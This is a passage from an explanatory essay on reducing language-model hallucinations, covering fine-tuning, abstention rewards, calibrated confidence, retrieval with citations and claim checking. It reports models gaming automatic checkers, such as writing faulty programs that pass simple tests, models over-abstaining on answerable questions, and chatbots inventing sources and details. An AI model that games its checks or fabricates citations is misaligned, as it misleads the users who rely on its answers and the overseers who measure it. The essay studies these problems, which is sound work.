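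The main study used one model and short answers, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or longer answers. Much of the harm can also be avoided. In the experiments, it helped to stop training early, remove the unknown facts, or replace their answers with "I don't know". In one comparison, half of the fine-tuning examples were unknown facts and training stopped early. Trained on the real answers, the model got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. Trained to say "I don't know" to the unknown questions, it answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That is about 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, a drop of 7 points in right answers and 35 points in wrong ones.

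The format in which models learn new facts also affects how well they recall them and how often they hallucinate. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the contents of Claude's constitution either through ordinary documents or through answers in a chat. Models trained on the documents recalled facts better and hallucinated less. The researchers suggest, but haven't proved, that this is because models already learn facts from documents during pretraining. Chat examples containing unfamiliar facts may instead teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about such topics.

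So the fourth premise is a warning about how to teach facts, and developers can act on it. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta kept Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. But removing every unknown fact from the fine-tuning data doesn't fill the gaps in a model's knowledge, so a model that didn't know Kalai's birthday still won't know it.

### The case for tuning

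The four premises are most convincing when people write the corrections and rate the answers. An automatic fact checker, by contrast, can score as many answers as the developer can generate. It scores the answers the model gives, so nobody has to list possible falsehoods in advance. If it compares each claim with a source, a confident tone shouldn't affect the score.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues tried to make Llama 2, an open model from Meta, more factual. They had it write several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by the share of its claims that a reference source supported. In another version, they used the model's own confidence in each claim instead of a source. They then paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model to prefer the better of each pair. Their seven-billion-parameter model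 had a 58% lower error rate in biographies and a 40% lower rate in medical answers than the chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback. The test topics were not in the fine-tuning data, which is evidence that the improvement extended to new topics.

Researchers have since applied this idea to models that reason before they answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta reported that a score for factual precision was not enough, because models could raise it by giving less detail or drifting from the question. When they added rewards for detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and answers contained 23% more detail.

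AI systems can now do much of the correcting too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and trained other models to fix ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. This result greatly weakens the complaint that people can't write enough corrections. It is less clear evidence about the second premise, because *Teaching Claude Why* showed that a model can score better on a target test without behaving any differently in other situations.

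Commercial models have also improved from one version to the next. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, with web search, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. In March 2026 it compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The second figure is lower partly because a response with one error instead of three still counts as wrong.

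These figures are better evidence for steady engineering as a whole than for tuning alone, because newer models also differ in their pretraining, reasoning and use of search, and OpenAI didn't measure how much each contributed. Tian's experiment gives clearer evidence about tuning, because only the fine-tuning changed. But it started from a high error rate, and halving a small one may be much harder.

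Training on rewards from a fact checker has a problem similar to that of training on human ratings. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the two simple tests served as an automatic checker, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed them. Suppose a fact checker accepts every true claim and 2% of false ones. A false claim in that 2% earns the same reward as a true one, so nothing in the training lowers its probability. If such claims are easier to produce than true ones, training may make them more common. A better checker reduces this problem, but the model's errors will tend to be ones the checker misses.

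### Has tuning failed, or can't it succeed?

The four premises don't show that tuning can never reach the strict goal. The first is about an unlimited number of falsehoods, but the goal concerns a fixed set of questions Q, and each correct answer rules out every competing answer. The second and third describe what often happens with particular training data and raters, and both have exceptions. Developers can avoid most of the harm described in the fourth. As far as these premises go, someone could tune a large enough model until it answered at least the required share of Q correctly and abstained on the rest. Nobody has done this for a broad set of questions, but that doesn't show it is impossible.

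There is a better reason to think that tuning alone will fall short. A model turns its internal score zᵢ for each token i into a probability with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential of any ordinary number is greater than zero, so every token gets some probability, however small. A false date is a short sequence of tokens, and its probability is a product of numbers greater than zero. Fine-tuning can make that product tiny, but it can't make it exactly zero. If a model gives the right birthday with a probability of 99.9999% and otherwise gives a wrong one, a million people who ask will get one wrong date on average. The strict goal allows no false claims however the random draws fall, so a tuned model that samples from its full vocabulary can't meet it.

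This obstacle is easy to remove. The software can use greedy decoding, or discard all tokens below some probability before sampling. The model then has only one possible reply to each question, or a limited number, and all of these could be true. But this changes how the system picks tokens, and no amount of further correction would have the same effect.

Tuning also has trouble with the other two conditions. It can teach a model to add a reference to each claim, but the model may invent references when it writes them from memory. Examples of good behaviour also cannot supply facts that the training text leaves out. The developer would have to add those facts one at a time, preferably as documents, or connect the model to an outside source.

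The graded goal is a more realistic target for tuning, at least on questions whose answers the model has learned well. Even on those questions, progress could be slow at very low error rates. If every new model cut its predecessor's rate of false claims by a third, as GPT-5.4 did on OpenAI's test, it would take 12 new models to get from 1% to 0.01%, and no later model would reach zero. Developers might also misjudge their progress. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test makes the remaining problems harder to detect, because they no longer show up on the test but persist elsewhere.

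## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A model can avoid many errors by saying it doesn't know when it is unsure. But on a test that gives points only for right answers, that earns nothing, while guessing someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy on every test scored this way. They also reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, such an admission may get only 3 or 4 out of 10 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

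They illustrate the problem by running two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would score, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%.

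### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an error costs L points and abstaining scores zero. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Here is how that works for three questions:

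| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 80% | 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 | Answer |

Answering all three questions gives an expected total of 0.40, and skipping the first raises it to 1.00. With no penalty, the model should answer all three. With a penalty of L = 9, the threshold for answering is 90%, and only the last question is worth answering. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses L = 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

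The rule comes from research on pattern recognition, which produced machines for reading printed characters. Such a machine can reject a character it can't identify confidently and leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for rejecting inputs and showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it rejects them.

Chow's rule assumes that the system accurately estimates its own chances of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper on classifying remote-sensing images, showed that the rule is no longer the best one if those estimates contain errors. Suppose a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right about some legal questions but is right only 60% of the time. With L = 3, it will answer them and lose an average of 0.60 points each time.

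### Telling a model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

They tried this in February 2026 with the full SimpleQA test and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model writes two independent answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

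In the first round, the questions didn't mention scoring. The published scores imply roughly these results without and with the check:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but also lowered accuracy. A developer who cares about accuracy rankings would therefore leave the check out.

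In the second round, each question stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining: none, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The average scores for the two lowest penalties, again without and with the check, were:

| Model | L = 1, rule unstated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
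| GPT-5 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule was stated, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so at zero the check instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. At L = 1, the check also helped when the rule was unstated, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile.

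Stating the rule also helps without the check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

But the models didn't abstain nearly enough. Even though they were given the rule, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

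Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question. Models may be better at noticing that they don't know an obscure fact than that their reasoning has gone wrong, which could explain the better SimpleQA results.

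Even with the consistency check, the models gave wrong answers to between 9% and 20% of the SimpleQA questions. Most of these errors seem to have got through because the model gave the same wrong answer both times it was asked, which the check can't detect.

Users may also dislike a system that abstains this much. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 30% of the questions instead of 1%, and about a third of the answers it withheld were right. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure, so the rate should be lower for everyday questions, but some people would still switch to a chatbot that guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so the developer has to choose a default. A default cautious enough for a pharmacist will withhold too many answers for someone doing a pub quiz.

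### Three-way rewards

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in fine-tuning. The usual right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, as an ordinary test does. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The model was the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which answered from retrieved documents. Averaged over four tests, training with only right-or-wrong rewards produced 52.2% right answers and 47.7% wrong ones. Training with three-way rewards produced 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, a drop of about 8 points in right answers and 29 points in wrong ones. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with three-way rewards abstained 84.5% of the time.

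Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. This changes the threshold, because answering now has to beat that reward instead of zero. On their main test, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for saying "I don't know" is best, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives 0 for not answering. If an error loses three points instead, the version with a reward of 0.5 scores highest and is the only one of the three with a positive score. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

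How many right answers a developer must give up to avoid an error depends on how many errors are left. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and lowered right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven right answers for every wrong one avoided.

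Training sometimes makes a model abstain too often. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when the model's attempts at many questions are all either wrong answers or abstentions. Abstaining always gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, so training keeps making abstention more likely.

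*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can spread to questions that the model could answer. If the model would lose points by answering everything, training may teach it a general tendency to abstain. Once it hardly ever answers, it produces almost no right answers for training to reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty's pull back towards that model fades at the same time. The average reward still rises towards zero, so training appears to be working.

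They showed the problem in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that it could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from about 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. A larger model's probability of answering also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen the training questions so that answering all of them would lose points, so this needn't happen in ordinary training, and it didn't happen to Wei and colleagues.

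A possible remedy is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information. It bases the reward on an estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly, then adjusts it if the model starts to abstain too much or too little.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Software can then apply Chow's threshold and withhold the less certain answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with the reward

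c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 20% confidence loses only 0.04.

If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward simplifies to

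q² − (s − q)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the model does best by stating that chance. The remaining term, q², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not reward choosing that answer, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and they removed some of the passages. The model answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, and a model trained with the usual reward answered 63.0% correctly. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for the first model and 37 for the second.

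On six unfamiliar datasets, however, the gap was 21 points, less than half the other model's 46 but far too large for a threshold to be reliable. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the confidence a model states while reasoning.

Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a model that must always answer can't end up declining every question. They gave correctness twice the weight. During training, their small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they used a separate component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so their result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

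He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever accuracy target the user puts in the prompt. They also found a reason earlier attempts had failed. A popular training method samples several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by how much the rewards vary. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the penalty. Rewards of −9 and 0 then have the same effect as −1 and 0, so the model can't learn that errors are penalized more heavily when the target is higher.

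He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have dominated the training. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions their smaller model abstained on from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, nine percentage points below the 90% target.

The results were much worse on a version of SimpleQA, where even their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, got only about 8% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. This implies that only about 9% of the answers it gave were right, so it chose which questions to answer hardly better than chance. Models of this size lack most of the facts in SimpleQA, and this one evidently couldn't identify the questions it could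 answer correctly.

### How far abstention can go

Abstention can help meet the graded goal, which tolerates a small share of false claims. If a model's confidence is calibrated, the average accuracy of its answers will be at least as high as the threshold, and usually higher. In the example with L = 3, the model has an average chance of 87.5% of being right on the two questions worth answering, well above the 75% threshold. A threshold of 99%, which corresponds to L = 99, would keep the average error rate at or below 1%. A lower threshold may achieve the same rate if the model is nearly certain of most of its answers.

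One of Mohamadi and colleagues' models, trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, answered about two thirds of the puzzles and got more than 99% of those right. This satisfies ε = 0.01 but not κ = 0.9, and only on a narrow set of puzzles. On a broad set of questions, abstention training can't meet both conditions unless the model already knows about nine tenths of the answers.

This method alone can't achieve the strict goal. As L grows, the confidence threshold approaches 100%. A model that was slightly uncertain about everything would then give no answers, but a model would still state any falsehood to which it assigned full confidence. Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory suggests that some of these errors will remain, because a model that can't store every fact gives some falsehoods the same confidence as the facts.

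Another problem is that sampling is random, so a user who dislikes "I don't know" can ask again and may get an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on a puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1, repeating each question until the model answered, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but the remaining responses, mostly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. Under the strict goal, an error counts even if it appears only on the 64th try.

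Abstention also doesn't make the remaining answers verifiable. If a chatbot gives September 10 as Kalai's birthday with 95% confidence, the stated confidence indicates how much to trust the date, but the reader still doesn't know how to check it.

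## Answering from retrieved sources

If a chatbot linked Kalai's birthday to a published record, the reader could check the date. Many chatbots now add links like this by searching for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone in Glasgow asks a chatbot, "Do I have to pay for prescriptions?" A typical system works like this:

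1. The model writes a search query, such as "prescription charges Scotland". The software around the model recognizes the query and sends it to a search engine.
2. The search engine returns a list of pages, with a title, an address and a short extract for each.
3. The software opens some of the pages and cuts them into passages, often of a few hundred words.
4. It ranks the passages by how closely they match the question, numbers the best ones and adds them to the text the model is continuing.
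5. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual, with a passage number after each claim. The software turns the numbers into links.

If the passages don't contain the answer, the model can write another query and repeat the process.

Many systems rank passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a second model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how well a question q matches a passage d is

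similarity(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (|q| × |d|)

where |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the question is (4, 3) and a passage about prescription charges is (3, 4), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage about hospital parking at (0, 5) gets only 15/25, or 0.60.

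A high retrieval score means a passage is on topic, not that it is true. Scotland abolished prescription charges in 2011, but a 2009 page listing the charges could score as high as a current one.

Once a passage containing the answer is in the model's input, that answer usually becomes the most probable continuation, even if the fact was not in the training data. But the model can still depart from the passage, because it picks each token from its whole vocabulary. Retrieval alone can at most provide a claim that a document supports, and that claim is false if the document is wrong about it.

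### Four ways a citation can fail

Some citations point to sources that don't exist. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the example of a review that the Australian government commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about AU$440,000. Deloitte refunded part of the fee in October 2025 because the review contained made-up academic references and an invented quotation. A model that writes references from memory can easily invent them. A system can prevent this by letting the model cite only the numbered passages and having the software supply every title and link.

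Other citations lead to a real source that doesn't contain the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", which cited the paper that introduced the test. That paper exists and the citation's details are correct, but it requires the test's questions to have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would miss the error.

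A source can also support a claim and be wrong. According to the summary of Voss's article, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". A chatbot that repeated this with a link to the article would be making a supported but false claim. The 4.2% is Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right. Voss writes that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of the other 55%).

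Finally, a model may answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to agree. If asked for the capital of Australia, it might write "Canberra" regardless of what the search returned, then cite a travel site. In 2024 Jonas Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of the citations in their experiments didn't reflect how the model had reached its answer. Researchers can test for this by changing the retrieved page. If the page now names Sydney and the model still writes "Canberra" and cites the page, the answer didn't come from that page.

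Under the strict goal, adding a citation after the claim is written does no harm if the claim is true and the source settles it. It is riskier when the model's memory is wrong, because a model that looks for a page to support a mistake will often find one. Readers may then treat the model and the page as two independent pieces of evidence, even though the model chose the page because it supported the claim.

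### How HalluHard checks citations

HalluHard measures how often chatbots cite sources that don't exist or don't contain the claim they're cited for. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads each conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so the chatbot replies three times. The prompts include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

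To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the three non-programming subjects and sampled five claims from each reply, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. An automatic judge searched for each cited source, opened the full text where it could, including PDFs, and looked for the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, a whole reply counted as a hallucination if it used something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up software package.

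Outside programming, HalluHard measures whether a source supports a claim more than whether the claim is true. It counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, and it may pass a false claim that accurately repeats a mistaken source, so a hallucination rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on whether the source contained the claim matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Extracting and checking these claims took the annotators around ten hours, because they had to understand the research papers first. Few chatbot users will spend several minutes on each claim, so a claim may go unchecked even when its citation makes it verifiable.

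### Does web search reduce errors?

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models from late 2025 both with and without web search. These are the hallucination rates without and with search:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
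| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, and it lowered six of the eight separate rates, mostly by a lot, which is good evidence that it helps overall. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming, are weak evidence that search ever hurts, because they are small enough to be chance. If search had made no difference, and each claim or reply were independent, gaps at least this large would still appear about one time in four or five. Changing how much GPT-5.2 reasoned also affected its legal rate more than search did, with rates of 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

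HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* differs slightly from the paper's table. It puts both models at about 30% with search, but in the table only Claude is at about 30%.

Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at ensuring that real ones contain the claim. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because titles appear widely online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text, often a PDF that the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias than GPT-5.2 and fewer research papers. Part of its advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, which aren't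 always the best for a specialist.

Longer conversations led to more errors when the replies needed citations. Each new reply depends on everything in the conversation, including the model's own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later. Programming errors became less common, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Both models are about a year old. Each company's more capable models generally did better, so the newest ones probably have lower rates. They would still need to improve a lot to meet the graded goal, which requires every claim to come with a procedure that settles it. If 30% of the citations don't back the claims they follow, the system fails that condition even if every claim is true.

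### Lawyers, invented cases and legal research tools

Voss reports that by June 2026 an unnamed public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

The count has grown about eightfold in a year, but this doesn't show that chatbots have become less accurate, because more lawyers use them now, and judges and opposing lawyers know to look for invented cases. The tracker also misses invented cases that nobody noticed. It does show that people often skip even an easy check, since these lawyers evidently didn't take the minute or two needed to look up a case in a legal database.

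Legal publishers have promoted retrieval as a solution, since a tool that searches a database of real cases should be less likely to invent them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to the 2024 versions of commercial tools. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated in about 17% of responses, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so in about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated in 43%.

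A system that retrieves real cases can still get the law wrong. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. To avoid this error, a system has to find the later decision as well and recognize that it takes precedence.

HalluHard tested general-purpose chatbots on legal questions, most of them taken from the Magesh study. With web search, 33.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2's lacked proper support. These rates look similar to Westlaw's, but the Magesh study counted whole responses and HalluHard counted single claims, so comparing them doesn't show whether the technology has improved.

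In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a more favourable comparison of three newer legal research tools, ChatGPT and human lawyers on 200 questions. The tools and ChatGPT all scored around 80% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored about 70%. The specialist tools did better than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. These results suggest that a search tool with a substantial error rate can still be more accurate than the people who would otherwise do the work. The comparison didn't include the products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't show whether they have improved since 2024.

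### What retrieval does well

Retrieval gives a model access to facts that changed after its training ended, such as the name of a new prime minister, and a single current page is enough. If the page contains a mistake, its owner can correct it, and the next answer based on that page can be right without any retraining. This takes far less work than fixing facts one at a time through fine-tuning.

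The improvement on rare facts is also large. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. The two tests were set up differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. About 3% of the answers in SimpleQA's answer key may be wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest score one could expect. But SimpleQA suits search unusually well, because every question has one short, published answer.

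Results from a Google test called FACTS also suggest that search improves accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions for which it could search and 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory. This is weaker evidence because the two sets of questions are different, and Google made both the test and the model.

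These results fit the theory, since neither the lower bound for facts seen only once in training nor Guo and Li's memory limit applies to a fact that a search engine can find.

Citations also make a system easier to audit. When a model answers without retrieval, an auditor who finds a false claim can't easily tell where it came from. With retrieval, the auditor can look at the queries and passages to see whether the search missed the right page, the page was wrong, or the model misread it, which matters because each problem needs a different fix.

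A company may be responsible for a false claim its AI system makes even when the system cites a source. According to Voss, the Regional Court of Munich ruled in May 2026 that Google was directly liable for harmful false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's "own statement". If other courts agree, companies will have a stronger reason to make sure their systems' summaries match the pages they cite.

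### When sources disagree

No simple ranking of sources works for every question. Someone who searches for the maker of SimpleQA may find both the AAAI panel's report, which names Google, and OpenAI's own announcement of the test. Preferring the organization that did the work gives the right answer, OpenAI, but preferring the newest page does not, because the report came out after the announcement. For prescription charges, the newest page is the better choice, and for product safety, an organization is a poor judge of its own work.

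Counting how many pages give the same answer is an unreliable way to check it, because websites copy from each other. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to a question, and each source is right nine times out of ten. One source that answers "yes" makes "yes" nine times as likely as "no". Three independent sources that all answer "yes" make it 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely. If all three copied the same press release, "yes" is still only nine times as likely. A list of search results rarely shows which pages are copies.

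The most cautious option is to report the disagreement: "The AAAI report credits Google, but OpenAI says it created the test." A reader can check both halves by opening the links. A system could go further and state only exact quotations, which ordinary software can copy from the page without a language model. Its developers could then guarantee that every quotation appears in its source. This is probably the easiest way to make a system's every statement true and verifiable, but those statements are only about what web pages contain. The person in Glasgow asked whether they have to pay, and a list of conflicting quotations leaves them to work that out.

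### When nobody has written the answer down

A search engine usually returns the closest matches it has, even if none of them contains the answer. A search for Kalai's unpublished birthday might return a list of Kalai's papers and a page about someone else called Kalai. The model then has several passages that look relevant but no date, so it should abstain.

Models often make up details that are missing from a source. In September 2026, *Calling the AI bluff*, from the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, tested whether 16 models, mostly cheap ones, would fill in details missing from web pages. Each page had a decoy in place of the missing detail, such as an old price marked "Was $493.00" but no current price. The models made up 70.7% of the missing details, but this fell to 20.2% when the instructions told them to leave missing details blank and not to guess. The best two models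 each made up only one out of about 36. Each model did the test only once, so the ranking is uncertain, but the overall effect of the instruction is too large to be chance.

Fan and colleagues found a related weakness using a separate set of short questions. Models often abstained when asked about artworks and research papers that the researchers had invented, but were more likely to make up answers about real ones that few people had written about. The researchers suggest that models guess about these obscure items because they have seen traces of them in training. A search would help most with questions about such items, if the model runs one.

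Some answers aren't stated on any single page but can be worked out by combining several. If one page gives a politician's date of birth and another gives the date of an election, the two dates determine the politician's age on election day, even if nobody has published it. A useful citation then has to include both pages and the subtraction. Retrieval can find the two dates, but it doesn't check the model's subtraction.

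## Checking each claim before it is stated

A calculator could redo that subtraction before anyone reads the answer. More generally, a system could draft an answer and split it into claims. A checker, separate from the procedure that wrote the claims, would accept or reject each one, and the reader would see only the accepted claims. This plan assumes that checking a claim is easier than writing a true one.

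### Is checking easier than writing?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes a minute. Similarly, a program can check a formal proof that took mathematicians years to find.

A language model also has to continue from whatever it has already written, even when a true continuation is hard to find. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". A model could still end it truthfully with "of the nine bodies that counted as planets in 2000", but such endings are hard to find. In March 2023 GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is one of the largest dwarf planets. A checker avoids this problem because it judges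 the sentence after it is finished.

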